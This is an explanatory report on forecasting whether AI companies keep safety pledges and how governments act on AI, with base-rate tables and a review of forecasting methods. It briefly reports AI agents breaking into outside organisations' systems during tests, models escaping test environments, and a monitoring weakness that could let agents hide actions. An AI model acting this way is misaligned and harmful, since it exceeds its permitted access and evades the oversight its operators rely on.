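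The best example so far of a company acting quickly on a new pledge is Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators, which it promised in September and had started by the end of November. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that, under the proposal, evaluators would see the company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings independently, apart from some confidential and security matters. The White House accord of September 2026 encouraged similar arrangements across the industry.

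Forecasts of whether evaluators will gain access to a company should be separate from forecasts of whether they will be able to vouch for its claims. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

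Companies attach many more conditions to a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call requires several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies committed to moving first, and the proposals did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

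*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus, reached a similar view of Anthropic. He read the prospectus as saying that the company would accept evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow down only if the industry did. The prospectus also described using AI to improve AI as central to the business and warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later the company announced the 14-day wait, which limits that use. His reading was therefore slightly too pessimistic, but the wait Anthropic was willing to adopt alone was short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. OpenAI likewise asked in November for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not fall behind those that don't.

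Competition law makes a joint slowdown even harder, because an agreement to train or release models more slowly could look like a cartel agreement to limit output, whatever its purpose. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. He suggests governments might arrange the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Agreeing on how to test a model is probably easier to defend than agreeing on when to release it. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the main way to verify that companies are keeping to a slowdown.

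A company can also influence its rivals without an agreement. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. This is an anecdote, and Amodei has a stake in its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Altman's promise to match the commitment on evaluators is stronger evidence that one company's action can lead another to follow. Over the next year, companies are much more likely to match each other's steps in this way than to sign an agreement to slow down.

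### When companies learn of incidents and disclose them

Incidents with AI agents in 2026 show how quickly companies notice their own failures. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions, such as running programs. In several incidents, agents broke into outside organisations' computers while being tested.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When the company made it public |
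| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations | From April | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies | May | Google disclosed it after a newspaper's inquiry | 18 September |
| An OpenAI research model reached the internet | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the training run involved | By 25 September |

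Most of these dates come from KTVU. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, on 20 July the company linked its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public. The starting month for Anthropic's incidents comes from Anadolu Agency, and the dates for OpenAI's September incident come from the Press Trust of India.

Two of the four disclosures came within ten days, and the other two took about three months or more. In the quick cases, the victim had already spoken publicly in July, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny in September because of the July case. In the slow cases, no victim seems to have complained publicly. A forecast of whether a company will disclose an incident by a given date should therefore consider who else knows about it, since a victim, a journalist or an outside evaluator can shorten the delay considerably.

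Detection can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic said in its prospectus that four models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. A mistake during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet, contrary to instructions. Meta blamed a similar misconfiguration, in tests run by the security firm Irregular, when it disclosed in August that its Muse model had broken into another company. These are examples of control loss between organisations, because an order about internet access was lost when work passed from one organisation to another. The incidents in the prospectus may overlap with the three that Anthropic announced in July, so forecasters should not add the two counts.

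Companies often notify the people affected by an incident privately, long before they tell the public. Anthropic said it had notified all the affected parties but did not identify them in the filing. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but newspapers have described only a few of these cases. The four cases in the table are therefore a biased sample, and the usual delay before the public hears of an incident is probably longer than in those four. Some incidents are never clearly linked to a company. In September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website using tactics that resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

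Legal duties may shorten the delay. Anthropic described its incidents at length in its prospectus, where leaving out an important risk could expose it to lawsuits. Since its shares began trading on 19 November, it has had a continuing duty to inform investors about matters important to the business. This duty is a reason to expect Anthropic to disclose a serious incident sooner than a private company would, though probably not a minor one.

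### Starting estimates by kind of pledge

The figures below are judgements based on a small number of recent cases, several of which involve the same two companies. The figures apply to the largest frontier AI companies, and a forecaster should adjust them when there is evidence about the particular case.

| Kind of pledge | Example | Starting estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap | Publish a safety document by a stated date | 75% |
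| Costly | Stop training for more than three months if safeguards are not ready | 15% |
| Verifiable | Give named outside evaluators continuing access within six months | 70% |
| Competitor-dependent | Slow down together with American and Chinese rivals within a year | 4% |

A pledge is easy to keep if the company already does what it promises or can do it with a few staff. The 75% estimate for such pledges is between the 60% of Seoul signatories that had published frameworks by March 2025 and the higher rate among the largest companies. It assumes that the company has produced a similar document before. For a first report, the estimate should be about 60%.

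If a pledge requires a company to give up revenue or part of its lead while its rivals continue, the estimated chance that the company keeps it once the pledge's condition has arisen is 15%. The estimate is low because the leading companies have retreated from such promises and their training pauses have been short. Brief pauses are much more likely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training afterwards, so a company that has just disclosed a break-in has perhaps a 50% chance of pausing some training for at least a week.

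Outsiders can see whether a company has kept a verifiable pledge. Anthropic's quick start with evaluators supports the 70% figure for such pledges, but it is only one case. If a verifiable pledge is also costly, the forecaster should start from the figure for costly pledges and raise it a little, perhaps from 15% to 25%. The increase is small because a company may worry more about losing its lead than about the embarrassment of being caught breaking a promise.

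When a company's pledge depends on what its competitors do, a forecaster should multiply the chance that the condition is met by the chance that the company then acts. If there is a 5% chance that the main American and Chinese companies agree on verifiable terms for a slowdown within a year, and an 80% chance that a given company then slows down, the chance that it joins a slowdown is 4%. The chance that it breaks its pledge is only 1% (0.05 × 0.2), because in the other 95% of cases the pledge never applies. A forecaster could therefore be 99% sure that the company will not break its pledge and also 96% sure that it will not join a slowdown.

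## Forecasting what governments will do about AI

A chief executive can usually decide alone to pause a company's training run, but the number of people who must agree before a government acts varies much more. One US department can shut off an AI model in an evening, whereas an EU law needs the approval of the European Parliament and most of the 27 national governments. The forecast also depends on which stage of a rule the question is about. An announced rule may never take legal force, a rule in force may go unenforced, and a rule that everybody obeys may be gone within a year.

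### One department with existing powers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent it a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. It switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

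The lack of a precedent is a weak reason to expect a government not to act when the legal power already exists and only one department has to use it. Both conditions held for the US order that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented.

The government reversed the order almost as quickly. It let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The order had lasted 18 days. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order and wrote the letter withdrawing it. He had nobody else to persuade, because no legislature had voted for the order and no published standard supported it.

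A court can also undo a department's decision. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which was meant to stop military contractors from using its models. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. An appeals court refused to suspend the label, but a judge in the other case blocked it. A forecaster who expects a company to sue should consider each court separately, because a win in one may be enough to block the decision.

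Departments can also get results without issuing an order. CNA reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. A forecasting question about whether the government will "order" a delay would resolve as no here, even though the delay happened.

### Orders from the president

A president can sign an executive order alone, but other people have to carry it out. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review in which the government can examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its release. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that he had put off signing it because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI.

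On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the review framework on time. It did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, five Democratic senators complained in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque. If we accept the administration's claim, a forecast that the agencies would meet the deadline was right, but a forecast that companies would know the rules by then was probably wrong.

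Agencies have a mixed record of carrying out earlier AI orders. In 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined two orders from Trump's first term and a related law, and found public evidence of compliance for only a minority of the requirements. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, so the true rate was probably higher. In 2024, GAO checked a selection of management and staffing requirements from President Biden's 2023 order on AI and found that agencies had carried them out. Those were mostly tasks that a few central offices could do themselves, which may explain much of the difference. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

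Presidents also use orders when Congress will not pass the laws they want. In December 2025, after attempts to override state AI laws had failed in Congress, Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to restrict some of those states' federal funding (Mollenkamp, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*). The order was quicker to obtain than a law, though much weaker, because government lawyers can sue on the president's instructions but only a court or Congress can set a state law aside.

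### Congress and the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a multi-year moratorium that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Semafor attributes the moratorium's failure to opposition among Republicans. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium voted to remove it once they saw it would lose.

Supporters of a disputed bill usually need floor time and the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. They can avoid both by asking for unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the request. Requests to pass two AI safety bills failed this way in September 2026. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in advanced models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican,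 objected that the rule might reach search engines and medical software. Paul offered a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused. A Republican also blocked a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as Belmore reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Two of Warner's less contentious bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

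A senator who objects to unanimous consent blocks only the fastest way to pass a bill. Senate leaders could still have scheduled an ordinary debate, but as of 21 July, Duball (2026) counted only 33 working days left that year when both chambers would sit. When a sponsor asks for unanimous consent on a bill that colleagues are known to dislike, the leaders have probably not found time for it.

Support for a bill in one chamber is also a poor guide to its support in the other. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to protect households from the cost of powering data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) reports that it then got 57 votes in the Senate, three fewer than it needed. The bill only required state regulators to consider charging data-centre companies, and most Democrats wanted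 a mandatory rule, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. They also did not want to give its Republican sponsor a success five weeks before an election. On 9 November, after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up another bill on data-centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The second bill would tell a federal regulator to protect ratepayers, so both its content and the timing may have helped.

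The main attempt at a broad safety law did not reach a vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws. The draft combined provisions that different senators wanted, the packaging tactic from the study of clearance points. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

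Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January 2027 they will have 56 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will need four Republican senators to end a debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more House members. Trump prefers "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and in September he signed a voluntary accord with company leaders. Democrats also disagree among themselves, as the bargaining picture would predict. Lau and colleagues report that some of those about to lead committees are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

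The states have moved faster. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That December New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, and Illinois has also passed AI legislation. Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so they did not need votes from the other party. Such control makes it easier to pass laws but does not guarantee it, as California's governor showed by vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that laws in these three states, along with Colorado and Texas, will keep setting the standard companies must meet. In November Democrats gained full control of six more states, which makes further state laws more likely in 2027.

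### The European Union's timetable

The European Union's AI Act shows that a law's dates can change even when the law itself is secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages.

| Duty | Original date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop using AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Began on time |
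| Document general-purpose models and manage the gravest risks | 2 August 2025 | Began on time |
| Meet strict standards for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Meet them for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the two high-risk dates. The bodies writing the technical standards were running late, and many governments had been slow to name the authorities that would supervise companies. Anyone who had checked these preparations in early 2025 would have had good reason to doubt the 2026 date, although the law had not yet changed.

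But late preparation does not always lead to a postponement. The code of practice that explains the duties for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, more than two months late, and the duties still began on 2 August. Developers could follow them without the code, which was voluntary. The duties were not enforced immediately, because the Act gave the Commission no power to fine these developers until a year later.

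### Chip controls and the risk of reversal

Most advanced AI models run on chips that American companies design, and the United States restricts exports of those chips. The Commerce Department can change the restrictions without a vote in Congress, and it has done so repeatedly.

| Measure | Date | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A worldwide system of limits on chip exports, the "diffusion rule" | January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply |
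| A licence requirement for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | Officials said in July 2025 that they would grant licences |
| An extension of trade blacklists to subsidiaries of listed companies | September 2025 | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |
| Permission to sell Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip to China | December 2025 | No approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia later halted shipments |
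| Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | November 2026 | In force from 19 November 2026 |

The US government relaxed these export controls for different reasons. An outgoing administration issued the diffusion rule, and the next one withdrew it. The government suspended the rule on subsidiaries as part of a trade truce with China. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it allowed the H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

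The H200 case also shows that government approval of sales doesn't always lead to shipments. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A forecaster who used the approvals to predict how many chips China was about to receive would have greatly overestimated the number.

The latest rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The week before, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting other chips. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying he did not want to insult China just before visiting it.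 The president's plans for the next summit may therefore be a better guide to when a new chip rule will appear than the department's progress in drafting it.

Congress is now trying to make such reversals harder through three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips and let Congress review some licences, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track where chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making equipment. A House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By July its supporters were trying to put all three into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

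The last committee chairman whose consent the three measures needed gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measures probably have about an 85% chance of becoming law, mainly because they have survived the stage at which Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill a year earlier. Congress has also passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

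A law may still leave the president much of his freedom. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act gives Congress 30 days to block certain licences by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so a sale he wanted could usually go ahead unless two thirds of both chambers voted to override him. An outright ban would be much harder to get round than a right to review licences.

### Agreeing to meet and agreeing to limits

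Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and discussed AI. At their summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Officials followed through in September, holding the first session during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

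Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen is harder to interpret. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told a television interviewer the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This describes a shared aim and does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims more than either government does, but it gives no text of any guardrails, and neither government's account supports the claim.

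An agreement would count as a limit only if both sides had published its text, it defined what it forbids, and there was some way to check compliance. The November statements meet none of these conditions. For instance, Bessent spoke of "major military actions", but nobody has defined "major".

The two governments have had trouble keeping promises that are much easier to check. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Outsiders can count soybean shipments but have no comparable way to count the AI models a country is training.

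Governments can also close channels for talking, and one side is most likely to do so in a crisis, when the channel would be most useful. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore it until November 2023. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two sides made little use of it afterwards.

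The chance that American and Chinese officials hold another session on AI within six months is about 85%, because the leaders want it and it requires little of them. The chance that both governments publish the same sentence about human control of military AI within a year is perhaps 25%. Biden and Xi agreed on similar language about nuclear weapons in November 2024. The chance of verifiable limits on how either country develops frontier models seems to be about 3%.

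### How well the pattern holds

These cases broadly support the expectation that governments act more slowly when they need more approvals. Commerce acted against Fable 5 within days, agencies took two months to finish the review framework, and the EU needed more than three years for its law. Congress has yet to pass a safety law for frontier models. The product rule does not fully explain these differences, because suspending two models is also a smaller task than regulating an industry.

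The exceptions depend mostly on what happens if there is no agreement. The EU took only eight months to postpone its high-risk duties, even though the change needed approval from the same institutions that had taken three years to pass the original Act. Without the postponement, companies would have had to meet standards that did not yet exist, so almost everyone involved wanted an agreement before August. The defence bill has a similar advantage, since few members of Congress want to be responsible for its failure. When inaction would hurt most of the participants, a forecaster should raise the estimated chance of agreement, even if there are many participants.

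A single authority can be slow too. Trump delayed his own executive order and chip rules, and his treasury and commerce secretaries disagreed in public. Each measure needed only one signature, but several people were competing to influence the signer.

Decisions made quickly can still last. The Commerce Department introduced its first broad controls on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, without a vote in Congress, and their core has survived many amendments and a change of president. Both parties supported them. The measures that collapsed in 2025 and 2026 mostly hurt a company or a foreign government that had something to offer the White House. Laws can also be delayed, as when Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and postponed it in 2025, before it had taken effect.

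### Starting estimates

Each estimate in the table assumes that the stages to its left have gone as planned. "Decided" means that the authority has issued the rule, signed the order or enacted the law. "Followed" means that most of those bound by the decision comply, or that the authority penalises somebody who does not.

| Who acts, and the starting point | Decided within a year | In force on the date set | Followed in the first year | Largely unchanged after a year |
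| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A US department that says it is drafting a rule | 60% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A president whose staff have circulated a draft order | 70% | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| Congress, with a separate AI safety bill that has sponsors in both parties | 5% | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| A state, with a bill that the governing party's leaders support | 50% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| The EU, with a formal proposal from the Commission | 30% | 60% | 65% | 85% |

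These estimates are judgements, and some rest on very few cases. The 50% estimate that a department's rule will survive starts from six decisions: the Fable 5 order, the first four chip measures in the table above and the controls of October 2022. Only two of the six, the H200 permission and the 2022 controls, lasted about a year, which gives 38% under Laplace's rule. The true rate is probably higher, because reversals get more news coverage than rules that stay in place. If a powerful company or a foreign government objects to the rule, 35% is a better starting estimate.

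For executive orders, "followed" means followed by the agencies that have to carry them out. The 50% estimate is a compromise between the Stanford study and GAO's more favourable audit. The 80% estimate for survival assumes the same president stays in office. If the other party is about to take over, that estimate should fall to about 40%.

The 5% for Congress is for one particular bill, and several are competing to become law. Congress passed no binding safety law for frontier developers in the four years from 2023 to 2026, so Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance that it will pass one in 2027. The new majorities raise that chance but the likely veto lowers it, and 12% for any such law that year seems reasonable. The 45% is based on how often federal agencies miss the deadlines that Congress sets, and it applies if an agency has to write detailed rules before the law can work. The last two figures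 in that row are untested because no federal AI safety law exists.

The state figures draw on California, New York and Colorado, and assume a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents. The 60% for the EU counts the AI Act's two postponed high-risk dates as one case, so two of the three cases took effect on time. All three come from the same law, so they are weaker evidence than three separate laws would be.

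A department that says it is drafting a rule has a 60% chance of issuing it within a year. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the rule comes into force on time, then an 80% chance that most companies comply, and then a 50% chance that the rule is still largely unchanged a year later. The chance that all four happen is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 19%.

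## Which forecasting methods have worked on institutional decisions

Most of the starting estimates above for AI companies and governments are judgements. Psychologists have been scoring the accuracy of political judgements since the 1980s. Simple rules have beaten individual experts, and averages of many people's forecasts have beaten most of the individual forecasters. Role-playing has been the most accurate method in a small set of real conflicts. These tests used different questions, so their results can't be combined into one ranking, and none covered AI companies.

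### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the promised safety report an 80% chance of appearing on time scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it does, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. Events correctly given an 80% chance still fail to happen about one time in five, so judging a forecaster's skill requires an average over many questions. The original version of the score adds the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure, so readers need to check which version a study used.

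The Brier score helps explain why it is hard to beat a rule that predicts no change. Suppose that 10 out of 100 agencies change a policy in a year. A forecaster who gives every agency a 0% chance of changing averages 0.10, and one who gives each the base rate of 10% averages 0.09. A forecaster who follows the news, sees many reasons for change and gives every agency a 30% chance does worse, at 0.13. To beat the base rate, a forecaster has to know which agencies are more likely to change. One who picks out ten agencies, five of which change, and gives those ten a 50% chance and the rest about 6%, averages 0.07.

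### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known test of political experts. Tetlock, a psychologist, recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of predictions they made at about 29,000, whereas *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts each of the three possible answers to a question separately, since a third of it is about 27,500, which is close to the smaller figure.

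In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes a typical question, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes: a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. Tetlock then checked calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't).

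The average expert did slightly better than someone who gave all three answers equal chances, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Formal statistical models did much better than the experts, and a group of Berkeley undergraduates did much worse. The experts were also overconfident. Things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The most important result for institutional decisions is that the experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of policy and of leader, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

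The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2007) objected that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock had deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, which experts would have got right, and the fixed list of answers kept the guessers from saying anything absurd. This is a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing, but it does not excuse their poor showing against the more-of-the-same rule, which was tested on the same questions. A better excuse is that the experts had little at stake, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and many probably answered off the top of their heads.

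Tetlock called experts who explain everything by one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. Foxes were more accurate, though they did not beat the simple rules either. They also changed their minds more after a surprise, revising their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But hedgehogs err in different directions from one another, and Collins reports that the average of their forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as good as the foxes' average. Someone who can consult only a few strongly opinionated experts should therefore choose ones who disagree.

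A "no change" forecast for an institution should assume that its decisions will keep changing at their usual rate. A forecaster who expected each of the six Commerce Department decisions discussed earlier to last a year would have been wrong about four of them. Tetlock thinks people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. A policy with a 10% chance of changing each year has less than a 1% chance of changing next month, but a 41% chance of changing within five years.

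### What the tournaments added

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for five research teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most questions were about events a month to a year away, and that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. The result is more convincing because IARPA set the questions instead of letting the teams write their own.

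Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament. In the first two years, on more than 200 questions, its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to different conditions, so it could estimate what had helped. Training people to avoid common errors improved accuracy by about 10%, and having them work in teams or prediction markets improved it by roughly another 10%. Better ways of combining their answers improved accuracy by 35% over a plain average.

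Part of that last gain came from making the average more extreme. If several people have each found a different reason to think an event 70% likely, the reasons together justify more than 70%. One method raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = (average odds)ᵃ

For example, if a is 1.5 (a made-up value), raising odds of 0.7/0.3 to the power a gives 3.56, which moves the probability from 70% to 78%. The adjustment is a mistake if all the forecasters read the same article, because their forecasts then rest on the same evidence.

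The project also put its best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their performance did not slip back, although sceptics had put their earlier results down to luck and expected it to. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters predicted events 400 days away about as accurately as ordinary participants predicted events 80 days away. He added that hardly anyone does better than simple extrapolation on questions five years ahead.

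The tournament is good evidence for averaging forecasts and scoring them, but weaker evidence about how to forecast organisational plans. Its questions covered oil prices, clashes at sea and the fall of leaders, and a forecaster with a good average score across such topics may have no special skill at predicting whether an agency will finish a rule on time.

### Analogies and role-playing

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested several forecasting methods on real disputes, such as those between companies or between employers and workers. Each participant read a description of a conflict and predicted what the parties had decided. The table combines results from *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) and *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007). Both papers used eight conflicts, apparently the same ones.

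| Method | Forecasters | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided judgement | Students (357 forecasts) | 32% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts | 32% |
| Game theory | 23 game theorists (102 forecasts) | 31% |
| Structured analogies | Experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies | Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |
| Role-playing | People playing the parties (105 forecasts) | 62% |

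The unaided experts did little better than chance, and they were no more accurate when they were more confident. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28% of their high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of their low-confidence ones.

Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a method in which experts list every similar case they can think of, rate how similar each is to the new one, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator, not the expert, then turns the answers into a forecast, for instance by taking the outcome of the highest-rated case. Suppose the Commerce Department orders another AI company to suspend a model, and we want to forecast whether the company will comply or sue. An expert might list the Fable 5 order, when Anthropic complied, and rate it 8 out of 10 for similarity,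 then list the "supply chain risk" label, when Anthropic sued, and rate it 5. Using the highest-rated case, the administrator would forecast that the company will comply. This method can work with two or three close cases, while reference-class forecasting needs many.

In role-playing, which Green calls simulated interaction, several people each take the part of one party. They read a description of their role and then of the situation, and negotiate until they reach a decision or run out of time. The organiser repeats the exercise with new groups and counts the outcomes. If seven groups out of ten end with the company limiting access to its model, the forecast is about a 70% chance that it will do so.

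An article in Knowledge at Wharton suggests why role-playing works. Conflicts go through several rounds of action and reaction, and an expert forecasting alone has to imagine them all. The expert may expect the company to offer a delay, but not foresee that the official will find the offer insulting, or that the company will then call a senator. In a role-play, someone has to respond to the actual offer. If Allison's bargaining model fits the case, the outcome may be one that no participant wanted at the start, which is hard to predict by reasoning from each side's goals.

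The evidence comes from only eight conflicts, however many people made forecasts about them. If the 105 role-playing forecasts were independent, the standard error of the 62% success rate would be about 5 percentage points. If the method's success rate varies between conflicts with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 11 points (30/√8). The 30-point gap between role-playing and unaided judgement is probably still real, particularly since the methods were tested on the same disputes. The 16-point gap between role-playing and structured analogies may not be. The 60% for the best-prepared experts deserves even less weight, because people can recall more analogies for familiar kinds of dispute, which may also be easier to predict.

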